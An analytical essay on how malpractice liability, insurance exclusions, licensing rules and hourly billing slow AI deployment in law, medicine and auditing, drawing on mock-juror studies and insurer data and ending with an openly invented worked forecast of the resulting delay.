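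These sanctions should delay AI very little, because a lawyer can look up a citation in a few minutes. But they make it risky to file AI's work unread, especially for people without lawyers, who may not know how to check it. In *Kruse v. Karlen* (2024), a Missouri appeals court ordered a man representing himself to pay $10,000 after he cited mostly fictitious cases. Amir and colleagues imagine a traveller who uses a $10 AI adviser to recover a $50 air fare. A 1% chance of a $10,000 penalty would cost him $100 on average, so he would drop the claim if he knew about the risk.

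### How liability can block a safer tool

Suppose AI saves a clinic $50 a case and halves serious errors, from 2 per 1,000 cases to 1. Without AI, an error has a 5% chance of leading to a $500,000 award. With AI, the chance rises to 25% because the patient's lawyer can point out that the doctor departed from customary practice.

Expected liability per case is the error rate times the chance of an award times the size of the award. Without AI it is 0.002 × 0.05 × $500,000 = $50, and with AI it is 0.001 × 0.25 × $500,000 = $125. Using the tool would save the clinic $50 per case but add $75 in liability, so the clinic refuses it. If each error does $500,000 of harm, that refusal adds $500 of expected harm to patients per case.

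In general, a clinic gains from a tool if

saving > *A* × (*e*₁*q*₁ − *e*₀*q*₀)

where *A* is the award, *e* is the error rate, *q* is the chance that an error leads to an award, and the subscripts 1 and 0 mean with and without AI. In the example, the clinic would accept the tool if *q*₁ were below 20%.

If most clinics use the tool, using it is the custom, and the 25% chance then applies to doctors who work without it.

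| | Errors per 1,000 cases | Chance of an award | Expected liability per case | After the $50 saving |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Without AI, when few use it | 2 | 5% | $50 | $50 |
| With AI, when few use it | 1 | 25% | $125 | $75 |
| Without AI, when most use it | 2 | 25% | $250 | $250 |
| With AI, when most use it | 1 | 5% | $25 | –$25 |

Refusing the tool now costs the clinic $275 a case. If the two chances change in a straight line as use spreads, with users' falling from 25% to 5% and non-users' rising from 5% to 25%, using the tool becomes cheaper than refusing it once one clinic in twelve has adopted it. Real juries would not change so evenly, but the example shows how a liability delay could end abruptly instead of fading over decades.

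### How mock jurors judge doctors

The example assumes that jurors punish a doctor for following AI advice that departs from customary care. Tobia and colleagues tested this in March 2020 by asking American adults to judge an invented malpractice case. An approved AI tool recommended a dose of a chemotherapy drug for ovarian cancer, either the standard 900 mg or an unusual 4,500 mg. The doctor accepted or rejected the advice, and the patient was harmed. Each participant read one of the four versions and rated from 1 to 7 how much they agreed that a reasonable physician could have made the doctor's decision.

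Tacconelli, Merane and colleagues (2026), in *How Following Medical Artificial Intelligence Advice Can Mitigate Malpractice Liability*, repeated the experiment in 2023 and 2024 with American adults, German adults and German physicians. The physicians matter because German courts rely heavily on medical experts whom the court appoints, while American courts leave the verdict to a jury. These are the average ratings:

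| Doctor's decision | US adults, 2020 (1,356) | US adults, 2023 (1,202) | German physicians (248) | German adults (1,358) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accepted advice to give the standard dose | 5.77 | 5.45 | 6.03 | 5.24 |
| Accepted advice to give the unusual dose | 5.09 | 5.16 | 6.07 | 4.80 |
| Rejected that advice and gave the standard dose | 4.55 | 5.03 | 5.79 | 4.94 |
| Rejected advice to give the standard dose | 3.87 | 4.74 | 5.31 | 4.73 |

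In all four groups, doctors who accepted standard advice did better than those who rejected it. When the AI recommended the unusual dose, giving the customary dose did not clearly protect the doctor. This is evidence against the jump from 5% to 25% in the example.

The experiments can't show whether using AI raises or lowers a doctor's liability overall, because none of them included a doctor working without it. Participants rated a doctor's conduct instead of reaching a verdict or setting damages, and they heard no opposing experts. Tacconelli and colleagues also excluded nearly half of their American participants, mostly for not finishing or for failing attention checks, though a real jury may include inattentive people. Tobia and colleagues got similar results when they put their excluded participants back in.

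Wei and colleagues reach a similar conclusion with a simple model of a doctor who can't tell when an unexplained AI is wrong. If she overrules the AI when it is right, she bears the whole loss. If she agrees when it is wrong, she bears only a share *s*, because the maker may pay the rest. Agreeing gives her a lower expected loss whenever the AI's accuracy is above *s*/(1 + *s*), which is one-third if she bears half the loss. Fear of liability could therefore make doctors defer too much to AI that their hospital has already installed.

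### Missing what the AI flagged

Radiologists face a more specific risk, because detection software leaves evidence of what they overlooked. Brown University's *Use of AI complicates legal liabilities for radiologists, study finds* (2025) describes an experiment by Michael Bernstein and colleagues in which more than 1,300 people judged radiologists who had missed an abnormality, in one case bleeding in a stroke patient's brain.

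When the description did not mention AI, 56% of participants sided with the patient against the radiologist. The share was 50% if the AI had also missed the bleed, and nearly 75% if the AI had found it. Among participants who read that the AI had also missed the bleed, learning how often its "normal" results were wrong lowered the share from 50% to about a third.

Bernstein's team then tested whether the order of work matters. In *Radiologist-AI workflow can be modified to reduce the risk of medical malpractice*, 282 participants considered a similar case, in which the AI correctly flagged a bleed, the radiologist disagreed and the patient received a clot-dissolving drug. If the radiologist looked at the scan only once, after the AI, 74.7% sided with the patient. If she read it before and again after seeing the AI's result, only 52.9% did, according to AuntMinnie's *Can AI reduce malpractice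 risk for radiologists?*

Reading each scan twice protects the radiologist but uses up the time that AI was supposed to save. A hospital that does this on its lawyers' advice will use AI without reducing its labour.

Jurors may also blame the wrong party when software is partly at fault. In *Blaming the Machine, Billing the Victim?* (2026), a third of 199 American participants assigned some of the fault for an accident to the AI system. After learning that an AI is not a legal person and cannot bear fault, they often moved that blame to the victim or the AI's user. A professional could therefore pay for some of the software's mistakes, and an injured person could receive less compensation.

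### How mock jurors judge auditors

The evidence on auditors is mixed. Software that checks every transaction may flag thousands of exceptions, and someone has to choose which to investigate. Olvera, Kipp and colleagues (2020) found that jurors judged auditors more negligent when AI made that choice than when human staff did. However, *The effects of the internal control opinion and use of audit data* found that, if the auditor had given a company's internal controls a clean opinion, jurors judged auditors more negligent for using traditional sampling than for using data analytics, which they took as a sign of a better audit.

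AI can also reassure jurors about an auditor's motives. In *Can artificial intelligence reduce the effect of independence conflicts*, jurors gave less weight to an audit firm's apparent closeness to its client when AI had done the work. An audit firm might lower its legal risk by having AI test every transaction while people decide which exceptions to pursue, so people would still do much of the work.

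### Reminding managers about the law

Managers decide whether to buy AI long before any jury hears a case. Lee, Larsen and colleagues (2019) surveyed 1,245 American managers in health care, retail and transport, all at businesses with at least 50 employees, for *How Would AI Regulation Change Firms' Behavior?* They randomly assigned the managers to groups. One group read a reminder that existing law, including tort law (the law of civil wrongs such as negligence), already applies to AI. Others read about a proposed general AI law, their industry's regulator or a privacy law, and a control group read about AI with no mention of regulation. All the managers then said in how many business processes they would adopt AI the next year.

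The average answer was 3.4 processes. Reading about the general law lowered it by 0.55, or about 16%, and the reminder of existing law lowered it by at least as much. Information about the industry's own regulator had no significant effect. Lee and colleagues think managers were reacting to uncertainty about how existing law would treat AI, which suggests that clear rules would deter them less than vague ones.

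The managers stated these plans in 2019, before generative AI, and the study did not select them for running law or accounting firms. The reminders did not significantly change managers' AI budgets. The experiment shows that thinking about lawsuits makes managers more cautious, but a forecaster can't convert a 16% cut in planned uses into years of delay.

### What insurers cover

Most professionals carry malpractice insurance, so the insurer pays most of the award. If the premium doesn't depend on whether a doctor uses AI, the clinic in the example keeps the $50 saving while the insurer bears the extra $75. The clinic again has a reason to refuse the tool if the insurer raises the premium for using AI. It has a much stronger reason if the policy excludes AI, since one $500,000 award could ruin a small practice.

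In January 2026, a standard set of AI exclusions became available for American commercial general liability policies, which cover businesses for injuries, property damage and advertising claims. The broadest removes cover for all three if they arise from generative AI (Jergler, 2026, *Insurer Interest in AI Coverage Exclusions Growing as Risk Becomes Omnipresent*). By April, AIG, Chubb, Travelers, W.R. Berkley and Berkshire Hathaway had filed to use these forms or their own versions. A review of state filings found 2,369 such exclusions in force across 49 states by mid-2026 (Rosanes, 2026, *ISO's generative AI exclusion is already on thousands of CGL policies*). The review counted filing records, so it doesn't show how many businesses have lost cover.

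These figures are for general liability insurance, which doesn't normally pay for a professional's bad advice, so a forecaster could easily misread them. Malpractice policies, which normally do, have changed much less. The vast majority of law firms' policies have no express AI exclusion, according to IA Magazine's *How Generative AI Is Reshaping Professional Liability Risk for Law Firms*. In medicine, The Doctors Company, a large malpractice insurer, had no AI exclusion in October 2025 and would still defend a doctor if AI played a part in a claim, its chief operating officer told Medical Economics (2025). She said some other insurers were introducing riders or special cover for practices that rely heavily on AI.

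However, Hamilton began adding broad AI exclusions to professional liability policies in 2024, and Berkley has drafted one, according to Insurance Insider's *Lawyers test case for professional liability AI risks*. The *Policyholder Playbook* from the law firm Haynes Boone quotes a policy that excludes claims "in any way involving any actual or alleged use" of generative AI by the insured. Read literally, that could leave a lawyer uninsured for a mistake in a letter because she used a chatbot to correct its grammar. The firm advises clients to negotiate such clauses.

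An insurance policy can also exclude AI-related losses without mentioning AI. Malpractice policies may pay only for "professional services", and the Utah State Bar's *Insurance Coverage Issues for Lawyers in the Era of Generative AI* warns lawyers not to assume that every AI-related mistake will qualify. In Britain, policies commonly exclude losses where the insured has signed away the right to recover money from a supplier. Most AI companies limit their liability in this way, so a firm could lose cover by accepting the software's standard terms, according to Browne Jacobson's *Questions professional indemnity insurers should be asking about their clients' AI usage*.

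There is little evidence yet that AI has raised malpractice premiums. American doctors' premiums have risen for seven years in a row, according to the AMA's *For 7th straight year, medical liability insurance premiums climb*, so the rise began before generative AI. Lawyers' insurers are mostly asking more questions, and many already ask law firms about AI, according to Insurance Business' *AI liability claims emerging in lawyers' E&O market, EPIC survey finds*.

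The market for AI cover is just beginning. *The AI clause that may already be on your contractor client's policy* (Rosanes, 2026) reports that in August 2026 no state-approved product replaced the general liability cover that the new exclusions remove. In October, the San Francisco start-up Harbor raised $10 million to monitor companies' AI agents, block bad decisions and insure the remaining risk (Insurance Business, *AI exclusions are spreading*, 2026). Amir and colleagues propose something similar for legal AI sold to the public, with premiums that depend on the software's measured performance. If an insurer charged less for accurate tools, the clinic in the example would pay lower premiums for halving its errors, even before jurors accepted AI as customary practice.

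### The record of claims

Few courts have ruled on harm from AI. Guha and Mello of Stanford reviewed 803 court cases and found 51 decisions about physical injuries from AI and other software, not all of them in health care. Tacconelli and colleagues ran their experiment partly because there were too few real negligence cases about medical AI to study. There are more disputes than judgments, because most malpractice claims settle or end before trial.

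In a 2026 survey by the insurance broker EPIC, seven of 13 lawyers' malpractice insurers had seen AI-related claims rise in the past year, according to Bolivar's *AI claims reach legal malpractice market*. Together the 13 cover more than 80% of the 200 highest-earning American law firms. But an insurer whose AI claims rose from one to three would count the same in this tally as one whose claims rose from ten to a hundred.

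American doctors are sued much less often than they used to be. In 2024, 1.8% reported being sued in the previous year, compared with 2.3% in 2016 and an average of 7.4% a year between 1991 and 2005, according to the AMA. MCIC's *Affordability and Availability of Medical Professional Liability Insurance* shows that payments to patients have also become rarer, but larger.

As a rough check on whether the fear is justified, suppose a doctor treats 2,000 patients a year and has a 1.8% chance of being sued. Even if every lawsuit ended in a $500,000 award, liability would cost $4.50 a patient. Refusing an AI that saved $50 a patient would make financial sense only if the AI raised liability to about twelve times that amount. The clinic in the earlier example starts with $50 of liability a case, so its work is unusually risky. For an average doctor, the fear appears to exceed the financial risk,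 though a lawsuit also takes up her time, disrupts her sleep and harms her reputation, and insurance doesn't cover those losses.

The small number of AI cases could also reflect a lag. *Error and discrepancy in radiology* cites data from Cook County, Illinois, where the first lawsuits came more than ten years after the introduction of ultrasound, eight years after CT and four years after MRI. Many generative tools came into use only after 2023, so courts may not yet have issued the first important judgments about them.

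### At their own peril

In interviews, professionals have said they worry about liability when they use AI. Yu, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Why Do Decision Makers (Not) Use AI?*, report 16 interviews with people from medicine, law, journalism and the public sector. One legal expert said that using AI was "at your own peril", and another pointed out that the lawyer answers to the client even if an AI company has promised to compensate the firm. A doctor did not want to be told what to do by software unless it also took over the liability. In *Understanding the Impact of Physicians' Legal Considerations on XAI Systems* (2025), all ten physicians interviewed worried that relying on AI without thinking critically could count as negligence. One was unsure how recording a decision to accept or reject the AI's advice would affect liability.

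Even so, AMA surveys found that 66% of American physicians used AI in their work in 2024, up from 38% a year earlier. The Best Law Firms and LexisNexis surveys show AI use spreading similarly among lawyers. There were few interviews, and some interviewees used AI themselves, so the interviews are better evidence of how professionals use AI than of whether they use it. Yu and colleagues found more enthusiasm for low-stakes work, such as administration, where a mistake is unlikely to lead to a lawsuit.

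Fear of liability probably does little to delay adoption but may greatly delay deployment, because it keeps professionals repeating work the AI has already done. The records an AI leaves may become as important as its accuracy. Chan (2026) argues in *Optimal Medical Liability for AI* that developers can design both the AI's recommendations and the evidence that courts will later use. A tool that records why a doctor overruled it could protect her, while one that stores only its warning could help the patient's lawyer.

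A forecaster should add almost no delay for liability when a professional checks the AI's work anyway, and more when the savings depend on skipping that check. That longer delay could end within a year or two if insurers offered cheaper cover for a proven tool, since policies usually renew annually. It could last a decade or more if insurers exclude the tool and the profession considers a full human check customary. Laws that require a clinician's review cause some of the same delay, so a forecast that adds a full delay for each will count part of it twice.

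AI might prevent some lawsuits as well as cause others, and once a tool becomes customary, liability will push the remaining professionals to use it. Forecasts often include the cost of errors made with AI but not of errors made without it, and so wrongly predict that liability will always slow deployment.

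## Putting numbers on the delay

Hourly billing, review requirements and reserved tasks slow different parts of a profession's work, so a forecaster has to estimate each part separately before adding them up. All the inputs in the following example are invented, so its results don't describe any real profession.

### A worked forecast

Divide the labour that a profession does today into 100 units, and suppose that AI can do 60 of them to a professional standard. Without special rules, the share of those 60 units that AI does in paid work after *t* years is

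share deployed = 1 − 2^(−*t*/*m*)

Here *m* is the halfway time, the number of years until AI does half of what it can do. It does three-quarters after 2*m* years and seven-eighths after 3*m*. If *m* is 3 years, the share after 5 years is 1 − 2^(−5/3), or 68.5%. AI then does 41 units, and the gap is 19.

Three years is shorter than the starting range of 5 to 15 years because that range already includes some delay from professional rules. The three-year figure is for a profession without such rules, a case nobody has measured.

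Now suppose that hourly billing alone slows 30 of the 60 units and lengthens their halfway time to 4 years. Another 20 units need a licensed person's review. Their halfway time is 5 years, and AI saves only 60% of the labour because people spend the rest checking. The law reserves the last 10 units for licensed people. Each year there is a 10% chance that the law changes, after which AI spreads through that work with a halfway time of 3 years.

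| Work | Units AI can do | Calculation for year 5 | Units deployed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slowed only by billing | 30 | 30 × (1 − 2^(−5/4)) | 17.4 |
| Needs review | 20 | 20 × (1 − 2^(−5/5)) × 0.6 | 6.0 |
| Reserved until the law changes | 10 | 10 × 17.9% | 1.8 |
| Total | 60 | | 25.2 |

The 17.9% is an average over all the dates on which the law might change. A change after one year leaves four years for AI to spread, enough to reach 60% of the reserved work. A change after four years leaves one year, enough for 21%. There is also a 59% chance that the law stays the same for all five years and AI does none of it. If the change can come at any moment, the average is

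1 − e^(−*λt*) − [*λ*/(*k* − *λ*)] × (e^(−*λt*) − e^(−*kt*))

where *λ* = −ln 0.9, which is the 10% annual chance as a continuous rate, and *k* = (ln 2)/3, which is the speed of spread after the change.

With the rules, AI does 25 units after five years instead of 41, and the gap is 35 instead of 19.

The delay in years depends on how much deployment the forecaster is waiting for:

| Units deployed | Years without special rules | Years with the rules |
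|---|---|---|
| 25 | 2.3 | 5.0 |
| 30 | 3.0 | 6.5 |
| 41 | 5.0 | 11.8 |
| 50 | 7.8 | 25.3 |

The delay grows from under three years to more than 17 because AI takes on the easy work first and the reserved work last. People keep 8 units of checking however long AI has to spread, so deployment cannot pass 52 units unless checking gets faster or the review requirement ends.

In the formula, AI spreads fastest at the start. Many technologies start slowly, and a forecaster who expects AI to do the same should use an S-shaped curve, which would lower the figures for the first few years.

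### Which inputs matter most

Changing one input at a time shows how much the five-year figure of 25.2 units depends on each. The ranges are also invented, though two draw on evidence. Law students who checked debt cases with AI saved about a quarter of their time, which gives the low value for labour saved. Over sixty years, just over half of American states have let nurse practitioners practise without doctors' supervision. That is a little under 1% of states a year, so even the low value for a change in the law may be too high.

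| Input | Base value | Less favourable value | More favourable value | Units deployed after 5 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Halfway time without special rules | 3 years | 6 years | 2 years | 17.0 to 29.8 |
| Work AI can do | 60 units | 45 | 75 | 18.9 to 31.5 |
| Reserved work, swapped with billing-only work | 10 units | 30 | 0 | 17.2 to 29.2 |
| Halfway time under hourly billing | 4 years | 8 years | 3 years | 18.3 to 28.3 |
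| Labour saved when a person reviews | 60% | 25% | 85% | 21.7 to 27.7 |
| Halfway time under review | 5 years | 10 years | 3 years | 22.7 to 27.4 |
| Annual chance that the law changes | 10% | 2% | 30% | 23.8 to 27.5 |

In the first row, the halfway times for billing and review move by the same number of years as the starting halfway time. In the second row, the three kinds of work stay in the same proportions.

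The general speed of adoption, the amount AI can do and the sorting of tasks matter most, and each moves the answer by 12 or 13 units. Sorting is the easiest of the three to improve. Classifying a company's review of its own contracts as reserved work, when American law lets the company do it without a lawyer, causes a larger error than misjudging the chance of reform.

More capable AI also widens the gap in this example. If AI can do 75 units instead of 60, deployment rises from about 25 to about 31, but the gap grows from 35 to 44.

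The ranking changes after 20 years, when the base forecast is 48 units. Varying hourly billing across its range then changes the total by only 5 units, because even slow firms have mostly caught up. Varying the labour saved under review changes it by 11, and varying the chance of a legal change changes it by 7. Forecasts for 2031 should therefore focus on how fast firms change, and forecasts for 2046 on what the law will still require people to do.

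### A later date and a wider range

The 1.8 units of reserved work is an average, and almost no jurisdiction would land near it. Under the example's assumptions, AI does none of the 10 units after five years in 59% of cases, and an average of 4.4 units in the other 41%.

A range of dates describes this better. If the law has a 10% chance of changing each year, there is an even chance that it changes within 6.6 years. AI then takes another 3 years to reach half of the reserved work, so the central date for that milestone is 9.6 years away, compared with 3 without the legal barrier. There is a 10% chance that AI reaches it within 4 years and a 10% chance that it takes more than about 25. The barrier delays the central date by 6.6 years and the late end of the range by about 22.

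Even that range is too narrow if the forecaster is unsure of the 10%. Suppose the true chance is equally likely to be 2% or 18% a year. The average is still 10%, but the chance that the law is unchanged after 20 years rises from 12% to 34%. If ten years pass without a change, the true chance is probably 2%, and she should cut her estimate for the next year to about 4%.

Mistakes about individual firms largely cancel out in a forecast for a whole profession. One partnership may cling to billable hours while another drops them early. Mistakes about the law don't cancel in the same way, because one ruling or statute covers every firm in its jurisdiction, and states copy one another. If *n* equally sized states each have a chance *p* of having changed their law by a given year, and *ρ* is the correlation between their decisions, the standard deviation of the share that have changed is

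√( *p*(1 − *p*) × [*ρ* + (1 − *ρ*)/*n*] )

With 50 states and *p* at 41%, the standard deviation is 7 percentage points if the states decide independently, 28 points if their decisions have a correlation of 0.3, and 49 points if a single federal law decides for all of them. Adding more states or firms to the forecast barely reduces the uncertainty when their decisions are correlated.

Billing can also produce shared errors. A slump in demand for lawyers would leave most hourly firms with idle staff in the same year, giving them all a reason to adopt AI more slowly.

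### How far a national forecast should move

A 16-unit gap between the two forecasts matters a great deal to one profession but much less to the whole economy. Economists often estimate the national effect by multiplying the cost saving in an activity by that activity's share of output, a shortcut known as Hulten's theorem.

Law's 1.3% of the American economy, medicine's 3.8% and an assumed 0.9% for accounting add up to 6%, which probably overstates medicine's part. Labour makes up 53% of costs in the calculation by the economist Daron Acemoglu that Misch, Park and colleagues (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence and Productivity in Europe*, adapt for the International Monetary Fund. If all three professions resembled the invented one, the rules would cost

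0.159 × 0.53 × 0.06 = 0.5% of national output after five years

This is about 0.1 percentage points of growth a year, assuming AI removes all the labour from the billing-only and reserved work it takes over. The average saving in trials of current tools is closer to a quarter, according to *The Projected Impact of Generative AI on Future Productivity Growth* (Arnon, 2025), a forecast from the Penn Wharton Budget Model at the University of Pennsylvania. If the professions saved only a quarter of the labour, the effect would fall to less than 0.03 points a year.

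So a national forecast should be adjusted by between a few hundredths and a tenth of a percentage point a year for law, accounting and medicine. The same rules could leave those professions employing many more people in 2031 than they otherwise would.

The shortcut works for small changes but can mislead for large ones. Suppose AI halved the labour that the rest of the economy needs while the professions stayed as they were, and people kept buying everything in the same proportions. The professions' share of costs would rise from 6% to 11%. Slow sectors hold back growth more as the others speed up, which economists call Baumol's cost disease. A forecaster who expects AI to change the rest of the economy faster should therefore give more weight to the rules.

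### What published forecasts assume

Most published estimates of AI's economic effect are the product of three numbers: the share of the economy's work that AI can do, the share of that work worth automating, and the cost saved on it. Acemoglu used 20%, 23% and about 15% for the United States, which gives a productivity gain of about 0.7% over ten years. The 23% represents tasks for which AI costs less than the labour it would replace, so it can include tasks that AI isn't allowed to do, such as those reserved for licensed doctors.

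Arnon counts tasks that AI can do at least half of, which gives him 40% of the economy, about twice Acemoglu's share. He bases his timeline on personal computers, the internet, smartphones and cloud computing, each of which 40% to 50% of workers were using at work about ten years after launch. He projects that AI will make the economy 1.5% larger by 2035 and 3.7% larger by 2075, adding the most to annual growth, 0.2 percentage points, in 2032.

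Arnon's forecast makes no separate allowance for professional rules. It reflects them only as far as they slowed the adoption of computers in law offices and clinics, and they did little to stop a lawyer from buying a computer. His figures by occupation suggest where an allowance would matter. AI can do 68.4% of tasks in business and financial occupations, which include accountants, 47.5% in legal ones and 23.1% among healthcare practitioners. Of these three groups, the one with the most automatable work faces the fewest licensing rules. But the figures come from a 2024 study of what language models could do, and later systems can do more, so Arnon probably understates the work at stake in law and medicine.

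Misch and colleagues model the rules explicitly. They estimate that AI will raise productivity across 31 European countries by about 1.1% over five years. They then use a European Commission database to identify the occupations that each country regulates. Halving the share of work that AI can do in those occupations reduces the gain by about 15%. Halving the share for work that the EU's AI Act affects also reduces the gain by about 15%, and halving it in three data-intensive sectors subject to privacy law gives a 10% reduction. Together, the three changes remove well over 30% of the gain.

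Misch and colleagues assumed the halving as a midpoint between no effect and a complete block. The calculation multiplies its inputs, so other assumptions are easy to try. If licensing blocked AI completely in the regulated occupations, the loss would be about 30%. If it cut the usable share by a fifth, as Backman and Makridis found for finance, the loss would be about 6%. At the halfway assumption, licensing lowers Europe's productivity by 0.17% over five years, or about 0.03 points a year. That is close to the lower estimate for the three American professions, even though the European figure covers many more occupations.

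A fixed percentage cut also can't represent a delay. In the worked example, the rules reduce deployment by 39% after five years but by only 19% after twenty, because billing becomes less of a constraint and some laws change. A forecaster who applies a 50% cut to every year will be too pessimistic about later years, unless she expects the rules to be permanent.

The Congressional Budget Office (CBO, 2026) expected in January that AI adoption would support American growth in 2027 and 2028. The American Enterprise Institute reports that the boost in CBO's forecast is 0.1 percentage points a year through 2036. CBO aims for the middle of the likely outcomes under current law, and its January outlook makes no separate allowance for licensing or liability. Subtracting the worked example's 0.1 points from the forecast would clearly be wrong, because it would cancel the whole AI effect. A forecaster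 correcting for these delays should shrink the effect in proportion. A 15% reduction, the figure from Misch and colleagues, would lower the boost from 0.1 to 0.085 points, which still rounds to 0.1.

Some forecasts are much larger. Fruits and Stout (2026), in *AI, Productivity, and Labor Markets*, cite an estimate that AI could raise annual global output by 7% over ten years. They conclude that forecasts differ mainly in their assumptions about how much work AI can affect, how fast firms adopt it and how much firms invest in reorganising. Professional rules affect all three, which may explain why few forecasters estimate their effect separately.

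### What the expert surveys measure

Surveys can account for rules because respondents can weigh them when they answer. For *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*, Karger, Kuusela and colleagues (2026) surveyed 69 economists, 52 AI experts, 38 forecasters with outstanding records and 401 members of the public between October 2025 and February 2026. The study came from the Forecasting Research Institute and several universities.

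Karger and colleagues showed respondents three scenarios for what AI could do by 2030. They told respondents that the scenarios described capability, and that regulation, social norms or integration problems could delay AI's use. In the rapid scenario, AI outperforms every paralegal and freelance software engineer. Economists gave that scenario a 14% chance, the moderate one 47% and the slow one 39%.

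Here are the economists' median forecasts:

| | All scenarios considered | If progress is rapid |
|---|---|---|
| Annual GDP growth, 2025–2029 | 2.5% | 3.3% |
| Annual GDP growth, 2045–2049 | 2.5% | 3.5% |
| Working hours assisted by generative AI, 2030 | 10.1% | 24.2% |
| Working hours assisted by generative AI, 2050 | 40.0% | 62.0% |

The economists surveyed expected AI to assist only about a quarter of working hours in 2030, even if it could by then outperform people at most cognitive work. This is the survey's most direct evidence that they expect a long delay between capability and use, although assisted hours measure adoption rather than deployment.

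The most common reason economists gave for modest growth was uneven and delayed diffusion. Some argued that gains would be smaller where human labour is a bottleneck, according to *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*, the Forecasting Research Institute's summary of the study. The survey didn't ask for a separate estimate of the effect of regulation, so a forecaster can't tell how much of the expected delay comes from licensing and how much from the cost of reorganising a business. Subtracting a further allowance for rules would count their effect twice, because the respondents had already considered them.

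Karger and colleagues also measured the sources of the economists' disagreement. For GDP growth in 2030, disagreement about what would happen within a given scenario accounted for 16% of the total variance, and disagreement about how likely each scenario was accounted for 0.3%. Most of the rest was each economist's own uncertainty. Better predictions of AI's capabilities would therefore resolve little of the disagreement, but evidence on how firms and institutions respond could resolve more. However, the scenarios were broad, and two economists who both imagined rapid progress may have had different systems in mind.

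The sample is also small, as only 147 of the 4,866 experts invited completed the survey, though weighting the economists' answers to match those invited changed little. Respondents saw charts of past growth as they answered, which may have pulled their forecasts towards the historical trend. In February 2026, a separate panel thought rapid progress more likely, but its economic forecasts were similar.

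Budget analysts have already used survey forecasts. Axios' *What an AI productivity surge would mean for the fiscal outlook* (2026) describes a Yale team that used one survey's results to model productivity growth of 2.5% a year for five years, up from 1.8% over the past decade. If respondents allowed for the effect of professional rules, the Yale scenario includes that allowance too, but nobody can tell how large it is.

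Forecasts of when AI will reach a given capability leave out the rules on using it. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines*, a panel estimated in April and May 2026 when AI would outperform 90th-percentile professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation. Assuming it happens this century, the median estimate was 2050 among experts and 2047 among superforecasters. To count, the system must be on sale and cost no more than five times as much as a person, but it doesn't have to be in use or permitted by any state.

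Those dates don't predict when AI will start doing professional work. An AI has to be good at contracts to review them, but it doesn't have to beat nearly everyone at everything, and the software that reads mammograms is far from meeting the panel's definition. The panel's short-term forecasts also underestimated the pace of progress. Experts expected that by the end of 2026, AI would complete software tasks that take a person 3.4 hours, with an 80% success rate. A model had reached 3.1 hours by 8 May, before the survey closed.

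Other sources cite rules as a reason for slow diffusion without measuring their effect. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) contrasts forecasters who expect AI to speed its own adoption with those who expect regulatory approval, liability and reorganisation to slow it, however capable AI is. It concludes that the data so far fit either view. Lawfare's summary of a discussion about labour forecasts on the prediction site Metaculus lists regulation and licensing as growing influences.

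### Mistakes and the data that expose them

Later data can show which part of a forecast went wrong, provided the forecaster recorded her inputs as well as her total.

| Mistake | What later data show |
|---|---|
| Counting adoption as deployment | Surveys of AI use match the forecast, but hours per contract or scan barely fall |
| Leaving out the time people spend checking | The expected number of jobs go through AI, but labour falls by less than predicted |
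| Applying one delay to a whole profession | The total looks right, but unregulated tasks run ahead of the forecast and reserved ones behind |
| Counting the same rules twice | Forecasts come out late for regulated tasks, even where the rules haven't changed |
| Using an average for a yes-or-no change in the law | The forecast for reserved work is too high in most states and far too low in a few |
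| Treating states' decisions as independent | Results fall outside the stated range often, and many states miss in the same direction |
| Holding capability at today's level | Deployment beats the forecast, yet the gap is also wider than forecast |
| Treating a delay as a permanent cut | The forecast fits the first few years, then falls further and further short |

In the worked example, a forecaster would have useful evidence after two years rather than five, because AI would by then be doing about 22 units without special rules and 12 with them.

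But a total of 12 wouldn't prove that the rules were responsible. A profession with no special rules and a halfway time of 6.2 years would also reach 12 units after two years, and about 26 after five, almost the same as the forecast with rules. Only a breakdown by type of work would distinguish the two explanations. If the rules are the cause, after two years AI would be doing 29% of the billing-only work it can do, 15% of the reviewed work and 4% of the reserved work. If firms are just slow, it would be doing about 20% of all three.
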